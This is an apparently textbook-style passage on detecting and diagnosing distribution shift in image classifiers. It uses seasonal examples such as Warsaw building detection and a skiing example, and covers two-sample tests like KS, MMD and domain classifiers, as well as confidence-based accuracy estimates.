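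The autumn classifier's accuracy in midwinter is 42.3 points lower than its accuracy in autumn, A(i, i) − A(i, j), and 46.8 points lower than that of a classifier trained on midwinter images, A(j, j) − A(i, j). With real images, the second comparison is usually more informative because it tests both classifiers on the same images. Some months are harder for every classifier, for instance because the days are short and the shadows long, and the first comparison treats that difficulty as a failure to transfer.

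Images from one day share the same weather, so 500 photographs from two days give much less information about a month than 500 from thirty days. Resampling single images would therefore make the error bars too narrow, so they should come from resampling whole days or sites.

### Building detection around Warsaw

Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection*, filled a twelve-by-twelve matrix. They used images of the Warsaw region taken on 65 dates between April 2019 and July 2025 by Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites whose sharpest images have pixels 10 metres wide. The task was to mark the pixels that contain buildings, and the labels came from Poland's official map of buildings.

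For each date, the researchers trained a network on one image covering about 1,500 square kilometres. They tested each network on a neighbouring strip of land and kept the best one for each calendar month. These twelve networks then classified eight small test areas, ranging from the city centre to scattered farms, on all 65 dates.

They scored the results by intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels that both the network and the map mark as building, divided by the number that at least one of them marks:

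IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

TP counts the building pixels the network found, FP the pixels it wrongly marked as building, and FN the building pixels it missed. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The best networks in this study scored a little over 0.4, partly because many houses are smaller than a pixel. In one image the researchers examined closely, about 30% of the errors lay within one output pixel of a building's edge.

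The table gives the results for images corrected for the effects of the atmosphere.

| Month | Dates | IoU in validation | Median IoU on test areas in the same month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 0.400 | 0.329 |
| February | 3 | 0.426 | 0.408 |
| March | 9 | 0.415 | 0.373 |
| April | 8 | 0.419 | 0.398 |
| May | 6 | 0.421 | 0.423 |
| June | 5 | 0.416 | 0.425 |
| July | 4 | 0.399 | 0.411 |
| August | 6 | 0.425 | 0.427 |
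| September | 8 | 0.425 | 0.393 |
| October | 5 | 0.425 | 0.351 |
| November | 5 | 0.414 | 0.321 |
| December | 4 | 0.422 | 0.174 |

Validation used new ground on the same date as the training image, so the light, the vegetation and any snow were the same. The small differences between the validation scores, at most 0.027, are therefore not evidence that the season hardly matters. On December scenes in general, the December network's IoU fell from 0.422 to 0.174. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of building and non-building pixels that it labelled correctly, was 0.586, where guessing would give 0.5. On uncorrected images, IoU fell similarly, from 0.420 to 0.221.

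In ten of the twelve test months, the network trained on that month did best. Networks trained on one month from May to August scored between 0.39 and 0.44 on images from the other three. The February and March networks mostly scored between 0.32 and 0.41 on images from February to October. The December network scored only 0.09 to 0.13 on most other months and 0.19 on January.

The December network learned from one image, taken on 25 December 2021, when snow covered the ground. Only half of the December scenes had snow, so the effect of the month can't be separated from the effect of the scene, and the result doesn't show that December is a bad month to train on. The network failed even on other December scenes, which suggests that it had learned the look of one snowy day. Romaszewski and colleagues offer the same explanation, and suggest that this network was selected for December partly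 because snow made the buildings stand out. They recommend combining several dates from any month with variable snow. They trained a network on each of the four December dates, but used only the best network from each month in the cross-month test. Testing all four December networks would have shown how much the result depends on the date.

The diagonal scores are also slightly inflated because every network classified all 65 dates, including its own training date, although on different ground. January has only two dates, and one of them is the training date.

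Some of the winter loss occurs even without transfer. The November network scored 0.321 in November, while the August network scored 0.427 in August, so November images seem to be harder even for a network trained on that month. The researchers point to the low sun, long shadows and lack of green vegetation to contrast with the roofs, but did not test these causes separately. The seasonal decline was mainly in suburbs and scattered settlements, where buildings are small. A test on another Polish city, Wrocław, gave an IoU of 0.468, so a change of place does not necessarily lower the score.

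### Sea ice by season

In *IceBench*, Alkaee Taleghan, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on six classes of Arctic sea surface, from open water to old ice. Their inputs combined satellite radar with other measurements. They trained two kinds of network, one that labels whole patches of an image and one that labels each pixel, on one season at a time. Their main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a network's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

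Both networks generally did best in the season they had trained on and much worse in others. An exception was the winter-trained network, which did best on spring scenes. The researchers attribute this to the mix of ice types, since thick first-year ice and old ice are common in both the winter training data and the spring test data.

They also divided the year into a melting and a freezing period. The patch network trained on melt-period scenes from all regions scored 80% in the melt period and 45% in the freeze period. Elsewhere the paper gives its performance as about 90%, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The pixel network performed about equally well in both periods.

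These results are less precise than the Warsaw results. The test set has 20 scenes, an average of five per season, and they don't show the same places in every season. The benchmark's standard inputs also include the month. A network trained only on summer scenes has no training examples with the value "January", so the month removes overlap, as the date did in the Santa hat example.

### Cattle a year later

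In *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize*, Uka, Pinto and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of splitting the same data. They used sensor readings instead of images to classify whether a cow was lying or standing. A collar recorded movement, a capsule in the stomach recorded temperature and rumination, and a weather station recorded the weather. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for lying and standing.

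| Test data | Collar only | All sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Random minutes from 2024 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Groups of new animals, 2024 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| One new animal at a time, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| New animals, 2025 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The random split favours the full set of sensors most. The capsule reported every ten minutes and the weather station every fifteen, so neighbouring minutes share readings that a model can use to recognise an occasion it saw in training. The extra sensors made results worse in 2025, when adding the capsule to the collar lowered the F1 for lying from 0.52 to 0.14.

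The fairest measure of the loss for all sensors is the drop from 0.89 to 0.49, because both figures average over individual animals, while the 0.94 pools all observations. Even this drop may overstate the loss. The separate F1 scores for 2025, 0.86 for standing and 0.41 for lying, average 0.64, so the 0.49 may partly reflect how the scoring treated animals that showed only one posture. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.62.

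The animals changed along with the year, and Uka and colleagues also found the postures harder to separate within the 2025 data. All the recordings were made in summer, over nine days in 2024 and three in 2025. The study therefore provides evidence about new recording occasions and shortcuts, but little about seasons.

### Did the mix of labels change?

A measured loss can have several causes that need different remedies. The easiest to check is a change in label proportions. If a classifier recognizes skiers well and walkers poorly, a higher proportion of walkers will lower its accuracy even if every walker looks the same as before.

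Chen and colleagues calculate what accuracy to expect if only the proportions changed. Let r(y) be the classifier's recall for label y on source test data. Then

A_exp = Σ_y P_target(y) r(y).

Under label shift, each label looks the same in source and target, so recall stays the same and the measured accuracy should match A_exp apart from sampling error. For the snow rule in autumn, recall is 0.872 for skiing and 0.931 for walking. With the midwinter proportions,

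A_exp = 0.428 × 0.872 + 0.572 × 0.931 = 0.906.

The actual accuracy is 0.482, so the change in label proportions explains none of the loss.

Chen and colleagues got a similar result for plankton. The proportions of the classes varied a lot from day to day, but the measured accuracy was consistently lower than expected, and the gap was about as large as the whole drop from the random test set. The appearance of the classes must therefore have changed. The researchers found no single cause. The new images were no more blurred or cropped than the old ones, and no one property of colour, shape or size stood out. Some of the difference may come from how the images were selected and not from the passing of time, because the training collection was curated, whereas the images for each test day were a random sample.

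The Warsaw study's design rules out label proportions as a cause. The test areas and the map were the same on every date, and the researchers excluded places where buildings had changed, so only clouds could alter the share of building pixels. In IceBench, however, new and young ice, which are hard for the networks to classify, were much rarer in the melt-period test scenes than in the freeze-period ones. The overall scores therefore reflect changes in both proportions and appearance, and only comparing recall for each ice type could separate the two effects.

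Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *DivShift*, trained networks to recognise plant species using about 7.5 million photographs from the west coast of North America. The photographs came from iNaturalist, an app on which volunteers share sightings. They divided the images in several ways, such as wilderness against heavily used land. For each division, they compared the fall in accuracy from one part to the other with the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two parts' species proportions, which is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the parts share no species. Accuracy generally fell by less than one would expect from the distance.

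This comparison is hard to interpret because a distance of 0.2 need not reduce accuracy by 20 points. A classifier with the same recall for every species would lose no accuracy from a change in proportions, however large. The comparison is still useful in extreme cases. In the skiing example, the distance is about 0.008 and the loss is 0.423, so the proportions of skiing and walking clearly can't be responsible. We also can't learn much about seasons from the split by time that Sierra and colleagues used, because it compared an annual event in late April, when volunteers try to record as many species as possible, with all other weeks of the year.

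### Changed inputs or a changed labelling rule

Once we have ruled out a change in label proportions, the remaining explanation is a change in P(X|Y), or how images with each label look. Both covariate shift and concept shift can change P(X|Y), so we use the other factorisation, P(Y|X)P(X), to work out how much of the loss comes from a change in each factor.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) give a method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. To see whether the labelling rule has changed, one has to compare the classifier's errors on the same kinds of input in source and target, which is possible only for inputs that occur in both. The method therefore constructs an intermediate "shared" distribution, with density proportional to

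p_source(x) p_target(x) / (p_source(x) + p_target(x)).

This is large only where both densities are large. Let R_source(x) and R_target(x) be the classifier's expected error at input x under the source and target labelling rules. The total loss is then the sum of three differences:

- E_shared[R_source] − E_source[R_source], the effect of moving from the source inputs to the shared ones;
- E_shared[R_target] − E_shared[R_source], the effect of changing the labelling rule while the inputs stay fixed;
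- E_target[R_target] − E_shared[R_target], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the target ones.

The first is large if difficult but familiar inputs have become more common. The last is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

For the snow rule the result depends on what counts as the input:

| Input X | Source to shared inputs | Labelling rule | Shared to target inputs | Total loss |
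|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and skis | 0.048 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.423 |
| Snow only | −0.001 | 0.383 | 0.041 | 0.423 |

When both snow and skis are recorded, none of the loss comes from a change in the labelling rule, and almost nine tenths comes from inputs that are common in midwinter but rare in autumn. Snowy photographs without skis make up half of the midwinter distribution but only 6% of the shared distribution. When only snow is recorded, the same errors on the same photographs appear to come almost entirely from a change in the labelling rule.

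This matters in practice because nobody can estimate densities reliably for whole photographs, so an analyst will usually apply the method to some representation of them. If the representation leaves out the skis, the analysis will attribute loss to a change in the labelling rule. This will suggest that the autumn labels are out of date, when the labels are fine and the classifier is relying on the wrong features. The decomposition is therefore worth repeating with a richer representation. If the share attributed to the rule shrinks, the first representation was probably missing something.

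### Where the labels come from

In the first section, we tried to choose between covariate shift and label shift by asking whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image, but this gave no clear answer for photographs. It is more useful to ask how the recorded label came about.

Suppose annotators label the skiing photographs by looking at them, without knowing the date. The photograph then causes the recorded label, and the season can affect the label only through what is visible. Covariate shift is a reasonable assumption as long as the annotators and their instructions stay the same. The plankton labels are of this kind, because taxonomists assigned them from the images. But one class, "unknown", was for objects the taxonomists couldn't identify. The line between known and unknown can easily move between labelling sessions, and this class had the largest drop in performance.

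If the label instead comes from outside the image, such as from a record of who bought a lift pass, the activity causes both the label and the picture. Two identical photographs of a person carrying skis across a car park could then have different labels, and the proportion of each might change with the season. The Warsaw labels also come from outside the image. A white pixel might usually be a bright roof in July, but in a snowy December it could just as easily be a field. The probability of a building given that one pixel therefore changes between seasons, although the surrounding pixels may still be enough to distinguish a roof from a field.

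In the cattle data, the inputs include both causes and effects of the label, so the data fit neither pattern. Hot weather makes cattle stand for longer, and lying down affects the collar readings. For sea ice, the labels are charts that analysts draw from radar images and other information, using partly subjective judgement.

A causal story of this kind makes it more or less plausible that the labelling rule stayed the same, but it can't confirm it, because instructions change and annotators get tired or leave.

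### Testing the covariate-shift assumption

Under covariate shift, the season gives no further information about the label once we know the whole input. Anyone with labels from both seasons can test this by training one model to predict the label from the input and another to predict it from the input and the season, then comparing them on held-out images. If the second model predicts better, the labelling rule for that input differs between seasons. In the skiing example, knowing the season helps when the input is only the snow, but not when it also includes the skis. As with the decomposition, a positive result may mean only that the input leaves something out.

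Without labels from the target, no such test exists. Suppose that deep powder hides many people's skis in midwinter, so that the probability of skiing in snowy photographs without visible skis rises from 0.05 to 0.50. The autumn data and the unlabelled midwinter photographs would be exactly the same as before. But the skis rule would now be right on only half of these photographs, and its overall accuracy would be

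0.95 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.725

instead of 0.95. Even a small number of midwinter labels would be enough to reveal a fall this large.

Smaller changes in the rule are harder to find, and the old data can be the bottleneck. In 1,000 autumn photographs, about 20 show snow without skis. If we label 200 midwinter photographs, about 100 will be of this kind. The standard error of the difference between the two rates of skiing is then

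√(0.05 × 0.95 / 20 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.053,

so a change has to exceed about 10 percentage points before it stands out from chance. Labelling thousands more midwinter photographs would hardly lower this threshold, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 autumn ones.

One part of the assumption, that people still apply the labels in the same way, is easier to check. The same annotators can label a mixture of old and new photographs without being told the dates. If their labels for the old photographs disagree with the original ones more often than two annotators normally disagree, the way people apply the labels has changed. This check works only if the labels come from the images.

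If the autumn set contained no snowy photographs without skis, there would be no autumn rate to compare with, so even a large number of midwinter labels could not show whether the rule for such photographs had changed. The labels would still be useful for learning the midwinter rule directly.

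## Detecting a change in unlabelled images

Labelling photographs from a new season takes time and money, but the photographs are available immediately. Unlabelled photographs are enough to detect a change in P(X), but not a change in the labelling rule. The usual tool is the two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.

### The two-sample test

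The test compares a reference set, such as a random sample of source images, with a set of new images. Its null hypothesis is that nothing has changed:

P_source(X) = P_target(X).

We compute a test statistic from the two sets, which tends to be larger the more the distributions differ. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. The user chooses a false-alarm rate α in advance, often 5%, and raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below α. If nothing has changed, a valid test raises an alarm with probability at most α.

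A test's power is the probability that it detects a real change, and it rises with the number of images and the size of the change. If a test raises no alarm, there may still be a change that it had too few images to detect. An alarm shows that P(X) differs, but it does not show why, or whether the classifier has become less accurate.

### What to compare instead of pixels

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and the distance between two such lists is a poor measure of how much the photographs differ in content. Thousands of pixels change if a skier moves two metres to the left, but photographs of a skier and a walker in the same fog may differ in very few. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) raise this problem in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* and recommend converting images into a shorter numerical description in which distances reflect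 differences in content.

One option is principal components, the directions along which the pixel values vary most. Another is the features of a network already trained on other images. A third is the classifier's own output, such as the probability it assigns to "skiing". All of these discard information, so two different distributions of photographs can look identical after the conversion. Keeping more dimensions preserves more information but weakens the test. Cobb and Van Looveren warn against features learned for the classification task itself, because training may have discarded information that did not help separate the labels in the source data.

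### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. Let F(z) be the share of images whose value for the feature is at most z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any z:

Z = max over z of |F_source(z) − F_new(z)|.

In the skiing example, the gap between autumn and midwinter is 0.90 − 0.42 = 0.48 for a snow detector that outputs 1 for snow and 0 for bare ground. For a ski detector, the gap is only 0.01.

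With K features there are K tests, each with its own p-value and chance of a false alarm. If 32 independent features were each tested at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The Bonferroni correction raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, here 0.05/32 = 0.0016. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less even if the features are correlated.

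Testing each feature separately misses changes in how features combine. In the earlier example with four quadrants, KS tests on the two coordinates would detect no change, however many points there were. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) compared several statistics on simulated changes in the features' mean, variance and covariance, and found that each worked well for a different kind of change. It suggests KS tests with a Bonferroni correction, or the maximum mean discrepancy described below, when one expects a change in the mean.

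### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features jointly. It needs a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two images are. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical feature vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. Users often set σ to the median distance between images in the combined sample. With source images x₁, …, x_m and new images y₁, …, y_n, the estimate is

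MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).

The three terms are the average similarity of two source images, the average similarity of two new images, and twice the average similarity of a source image to a new one. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel, apart from sampling error.

In the skiing example, which has four kinds of photograph, a simpler kernel could be 1 if two photographs are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two random autumn photographs match with probability 0.464, two midwinter ones with probability 0.417, and one from each season with probability 0.215, so MMD² is 0.464 + 0.417 − 2 × 0.215 ≈ 0.45. A kernel that compared only whether skis are visible would give 0.0002.

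A permutation test turns the statistic into a p-value. We pool the source and new images, randomly split them into two sets of the original sizes, and recompute MMD². Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic gets by chance. If b of B random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B). With 999 splits, the p-value cannot be smaller than 0.001.

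With a suitable kernel and enough images, MMD detects any difference between distributions, including the one between the quadrants. With a limited sample, its power depends heavily on the kernel. The computing time grows with the square of the number of images.

### The domain classifier

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell source images from target images. To test for a change with one, we take equal numbers of source and target images, divide both sets in half, train on the first halves, and measure accuracy on the second halves. If P(X) has not changed, no model can do better than chance, so the number of correct predictions among n held-out images follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5.

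In the skiing example, the best possible domain classifier assigns each kind of photograph to the season in which it is more common. For snow with skis, equally common in both, either answer will do. Its accuracy is

½ × (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.55) = 0.74.

This equals ½ × (1 + 0.48), where 0.48 is the difference between the seasons from Ben-David's bound. On 50 held-out images we would expect 37 correct answers, which gives

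z = (37 − 25) / √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.4.

Guessing would produce 37 or more correct answers only about once in 2,000 tries. The photographs the model most confidently assigns to midwinter also show what has changed, in this case snow without skis. The same model can later supply weights for retraining.

A domain classifier will use any clue to the date, even if the scenes have not changed. *What Changed?* (2026) therefore excludes features that increase steadily with time, since they separate any two periods of an unchanged stream. A date printed in the corner of each photograph would have the same effect, so it should be cropped out first. The paper's method also returns a separate verdict, "incomparable", when the domain classifier can separate two periods almost perfectly, because they then overlap too little to check whether the labelling rule has changed.

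### Testing the classifier's outputs

The deployed classifier's outputs are the easiest thing to test because they already exist. The reference images should be ones the classifier was not trained on, since its outputs on training images may differ from its outputs on any new photograph.

In the skiing example, the result depends on which rule the classifier learned.

| Classifier | Labelled "skiing" in autumn | Labelled "skiing" in midwinter |
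|---|---|---|
| Snow rule | 42% | 90% |
| Skis rule | 43% | 42% |

About 20 photographs from each season are enough to make the snow rule's jump statistically significant. The jump is also too large for label shift to explain. In autumn the snow rule labels 87% of skiing photographs "skiing", so under label shift it could label at most 87% of the new photographs "skiing", even if everyone in them were skiing.

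A change that affects nearly half of all photographs barely changes the outputs of the skis rule. A domain classifier given only these outputs would be right 50.5% of the time, and would need about 38,000 held-out images for its expected score to reach the usual 5% threshold. Missing the change does no harm here, because the skis rule still works in midwinter. But accuracy can fall while the outputs stay the same, as would happen in the earlier variant with deep powder.

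### "Failing Loudly"

The best-known comparison of these methods is by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*. They used two standard collections of tiny images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They added noise to the test images, rotated, shifted and enlarged them, removed images of one class, or added adversarial perturbations designed to mislead a classifier. They made these alterations at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or all of the images. For each alteration, they ran the tests at α = 0.05 on 10 to 10,000 new images and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

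The table gives the share of these shifts that some of the tests detected. The researchers ran MMD on no more than 1,000 new images because it requires a lot of computation.

| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| KS on classifier's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
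| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| MMD on features of an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the output probabilities did best overall, which surprised the researchers because the theory behind testing outputs assumes label shift. The domain classifier did badly with few images, since it has to learn from half of them, but it caught up when it had more. Using raw pixels hurt mainly MMD, and hurt it less as the number of images grew. The images had at most 3,072 pixel values, so the comparison understates the difficulty of using raw pixels with full-sized photographs.

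The averages combine widely different detection rates. With 100 new images, the KS tests on outputs detected 70% of the large rotations, shifts and enlargements, but only 7% of the cases where images of one class were missing. They detected 64% of the alterations that affected every image and 25% of those that affected one image in ten.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated the protocol and found similar results. For rotated, shifted and enlarged images, the median p-values of the KS and MMD tests fell below the threshold with 200 or more images if all were altered, and with 500 or more if half were. If only a tenth were altered, the median p-values never fell below the threshold.

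None of these alterations resembles a change of season. Most also distort the object the classifier must recognise, which favours tests that use the classifier's outputs. A classifier that ignores the background could give the same answers before and after a snowfall, and the experiments did not include a change of that kind.

### Later comparisons on network features

Research on medical images has since tested subtler changes. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used about 130,000 photographs of the retina and changed the proportions of different patients and image qualities. As in the skiing example, every kind of new image already occurred in the reference data, so looking for unusual single images would not have worked. The domain classifier did best overall. After training on 1,000 images from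 each distribution, it detected a change in image quality in 81% of trials with 100 test images and in all trials with 500. When the images were reduced from 512 to 96 pixels across, the detection rate with 100 test images fell to 45%. A patient's sex is invisible to the naked eye in such images, and the classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect a change in the proportion of women in 79% of trials. These results are compatible with the domain classifier's weaker results in *Failing Loudly*, because Koch and colleagues gave it far more images to learn from.

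*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods that don't require training a new model for every test: KS tests on a classifier's outputs and MMD on the features of several networks. The output tests were better at detecting a change in the frequency of a disease, and the feature tests were better at detecting a change in the images. When the mix of scanners changed in a set of mammograms, the output tests detected 25% of the changes with 250 new examinations, while MMD detected at least 80% with every trained network. For subtle changes, the most useful features came from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. One trained only on everyday photographs did as well as specialised ones in some cases, which helps anyone without a large archive. With 1,000 images,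 running both kinds of test and correcting for the number of tests detected nearly all the changes more than 80% of the time.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) report a close counterpart to the skis rule in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They took two networks that classify chest X-rays and moved the internal features in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. MMD on the features raised an alarm in all six cases, while MMD on the outputs raised none. They also made 30 alterations to the images themselves, such as blurring and changes of brightness, and compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images. The feature test flagged 97% of these cases and the output test flagged 52%. Each test raised only one or two false alarms in 30 tests on unaltered images, so a higher false-alarm rate does not explain the gap.

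Feature tests also miss some changes. Badea and colleagues reduced the features to 64 principal components, and the test missed all six changes that moved the features only in directions outside those components. In two other networks, they tried six shifts that each moved the outputs by a fixed amount. The output test detected all four of the larger shifts, but the feature test detected none of the six. These results support running both kinds of test.

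In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) switched between collections of aerial photographs, which lowered one network's accuracy from 98% to 84%. Tests on that network's features generally detected the change more often as the number of new images rose from 16 to 64. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test that adds up squared gaps instead of taking the largest one, did well even with 16. Methods that score each image separately did much worse, at 0.71 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rates cover only shifted images, so they don't show how often the tests would raise false alarms. The collections also differ in place and equipment, so the results give little evidence about seasons in particular.

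### Choosing the reference images

A test that compares midwinter photographs with autumn ones will raise an alarm every winter. The alarm is correct, but the user could have predicted it from the date. Mixing the seasons in the reference set doesn't solve the problem. The difference between midwinter photographs and an equal mixture of autumn and midwinter ones is 0.24, half the difference between the two seasons, and the best domain classifier is still right 62% of the time. With enough images, the test would raise an alarm in both seasons.

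Using last month's images as the reference works well for detecting sudden changes such as a dirty lens, but the first heavy snowfall will also trigger an alarm. Comparing images over shorter gaps can miss gradual change. If snow built up in the valley over twelve weeks, and each week's images differed from the previous week's by a total variation distance of only 0.04, the best domain classifier would be right 52% of the time. On 200 held-out images, its accuracy would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so most weekly tests would miss the change even if the photographs changed substantially over the twelve weeks.

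Comparing January with the previous January removes the regular part of the seasonal change. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (2026) measured the benefit in simulated customer data. In one simulation with strong seasonality, whose peak moved by four months over the course of the data, the false alarm rate was 0.287 when comparing adjacent periods and 0.0023 when comparing with the previous year. But in one variant the yearly comparison found fewer of the real declines, 70% against 86%. Customer records are much simpler than photographs, so these figures may not apply to images.

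A yearly comparison requires at least a year of images, and two Januaries can differ a lot in snowfall. The comparison also does not measure whether the classifier worked last winter, so if the snow rule was already failing then, a second identical winter will not trigger an alarm.

Another approach is to state which changes are acceptable. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a test in which the user chooses a context, such as the time of day or the weather, that may vary freely. The test compares source and new images given their context, and raises an alarm only for differences that the context can't explain. An ordinary permutation test would not work, because shuffling the names "source" and "new" also breaks their connection with the context. The method instead estimates how likely an image with a given context is to be new, and reassigns the names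 with those probabilities.

Suppose we make snow the context in the skiing example. The test would not raise an alarm if winter only made snowy photographs more common. But the share of snowy photographs with visible skis also falls, so a test on features that include the skis would still detect the change that breaks the snow rule. The calendar month would not work as a context because it removes overlap, as the date did in the Santa hat example.

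### Testing every day

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. Over a 90-day winter with independent daily tests, we should expect 4.5 false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 99%.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of testing on unchanged census data. The population stability index, a comparison of histograms common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days with 200 records. A domain classifier averaged three false alarms with 50 records and 0.4 with 200. Both methods used fixed thresholds, regardless of sample size. KS tests averaged 0.2 to 0.4 false alarms at these batch sizes. Thirty tests at the 5% level should give 1.5, so the tests were evidently stricter than their nominal level. Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are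 the same with and without it.

Many systems test a sliding window of the latest images each time a new one arrives. Consecutive tests share almost all their data, so their results are strongly correlated. Cobb and Van Looveren showed in their paper on sequential detectors that the usual thresholds can then give false-alarm rates orders of magnitude below the nominal one. When this happens, the detector reacts more slowly than the user intended.

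It is better to choose the average time between false alarms directly and set the threshold by simulation on reference data. *Sequential Monitoring of Image Streams Using Energy Statistics* (2026) sets this average at about 100 windows, or roughly three months at one window a day. Control charts, which *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends for medical AI, work similarly. They plot a statistic over time, with limits that keep the rate of false alarms below a chosen level. For outdoor photographs, the reference data must include normal seasonal variation.

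### Several pictures of the same moment

All the tests above assume independent images, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Pictures taken in bursts violate this assumption. If the 50 held-out images in the domain-classifier example were five bursts of ten nearly identical pictures, they would contain about as much information as five images, and the z of 3.4 would shrink to about 1.1, which is not significant.

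The remedy is to keep related images together. Roschewitz and colleagues had four mammograms from each examination and permuted whole examinations, because permuting single images would have produced too many false alarms. Images from outdoor cameras need to be grouped by at least a whole day, as they were for the error bars in a seasonal test, and a domain classifier needs training and held-out images from different days.

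This makes the number of days more important than the number of pictures. With three days in each set, there are only 20 ways to divide the six days, and swapping the two sets leaves MMD unchanged. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/20 = 0.10, even with thousands of pictures per day. With five days in each set, the limit is 2/252, or about 0.008.

### Trivial changes in large samples

With enough images, a two-sample test rejects the null hypothesis even when the difference is too small to matter. The share of photographs that the skis rule labels "skiing" changes by one percentage point between autumn and midwinter. With 1,000 photographs per season, this change is well within chance (z ≈ 0.5), but with 20,000 per season it is significant (z ≈ 2.0).

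Rabanser and colleagues found a real shift in MNIST, whose standard training and test sets are supposed to follow the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a KS test on the pixels gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. They judged the difference harmless to the classifier.

A p-value should therefore come with a measure of the size of the change, such as the domain classifier's accuracy. An accuracy of 74% indicates a large change whether there are 50 images or 50,000, and one of 50.5% indicates a tiny change even when it is statistically significant. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) accounts for size in the test itself by replacing the null hypothesis of equality with one of sufficient closeness. The user then has to decide how much difference is acceptable. A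 distance between images isn't enough to decide this, because the same distance goes with a 42-point drop in accuracy for the snow rule and no drop for the skis rule.

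## Judging whether a change harms the classifier

The change from autumn to midwinter lowers the snow rule's accuracy by 42 percentage points but does not lower the skis rule's. No statistic of P(X) alone can therefore measure harm, because harm depends on the errors a particular classifier makes.

A shift is harmful if it raises the classifier's error by more than a tolerance ε that the user sets in advance:

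R_target(h) > R_source(h) + ε.

Any other shift is benign. With a tolerance of 0.05, the shift to midwinter is harmful for the snow rule, whose error rises from 0.095 to 0.518, and benign for the skis rule, whose error stays at 0.05. Held-out labelled source images are enough to estimate the source error, but estimating the target error requires either new labels or an assumption that replaces them.

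### Confidence as a substitute for labels

Most classifiers compute a probability for each label, and the highest of these is the classifier's confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it correctly labels 90% of the images on which its confidence is 90%. Its average confidence on a set of images then equals its accuracy on them, so the simplest way to estimate accuracy in a new season without labels is to average the confidence on the new images. Using this estimate means assuming that a classifier calibrated on the source is also calibrated on the target.

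The skiing example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that a model uses only the ground and is perfectly calibrated in autumn. Its confidence is 0.907 on snow, where it answers "skiing", and 0.903 on bare ground, where it answers "walking". In midwinter its average confidence is

0.90 × 0.907 + 0.10 × 0.903 = 0.907.

The estimated accuracy is about 91%, slightly higher than in autumn, but the actual accuracy is 48%. The model's confidence is almost the same on both kinds of ground, so no change in the weather could lower it.

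Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed another method that uses the same outputs, called average thresholded confidence. They choose a threshold so that the share of source images with confidence above it equals the classifier's accuracy on the source. The share of new images above that threshold is the estimated accuracy on the new images. If a classifier is right on 90% of source images, and 90% of all source images have confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 75% of the new images exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The method doesn't need calibrated confidence on the new images, but it assumes that the share of them above the old threshold still equals the classifier's accuracy.

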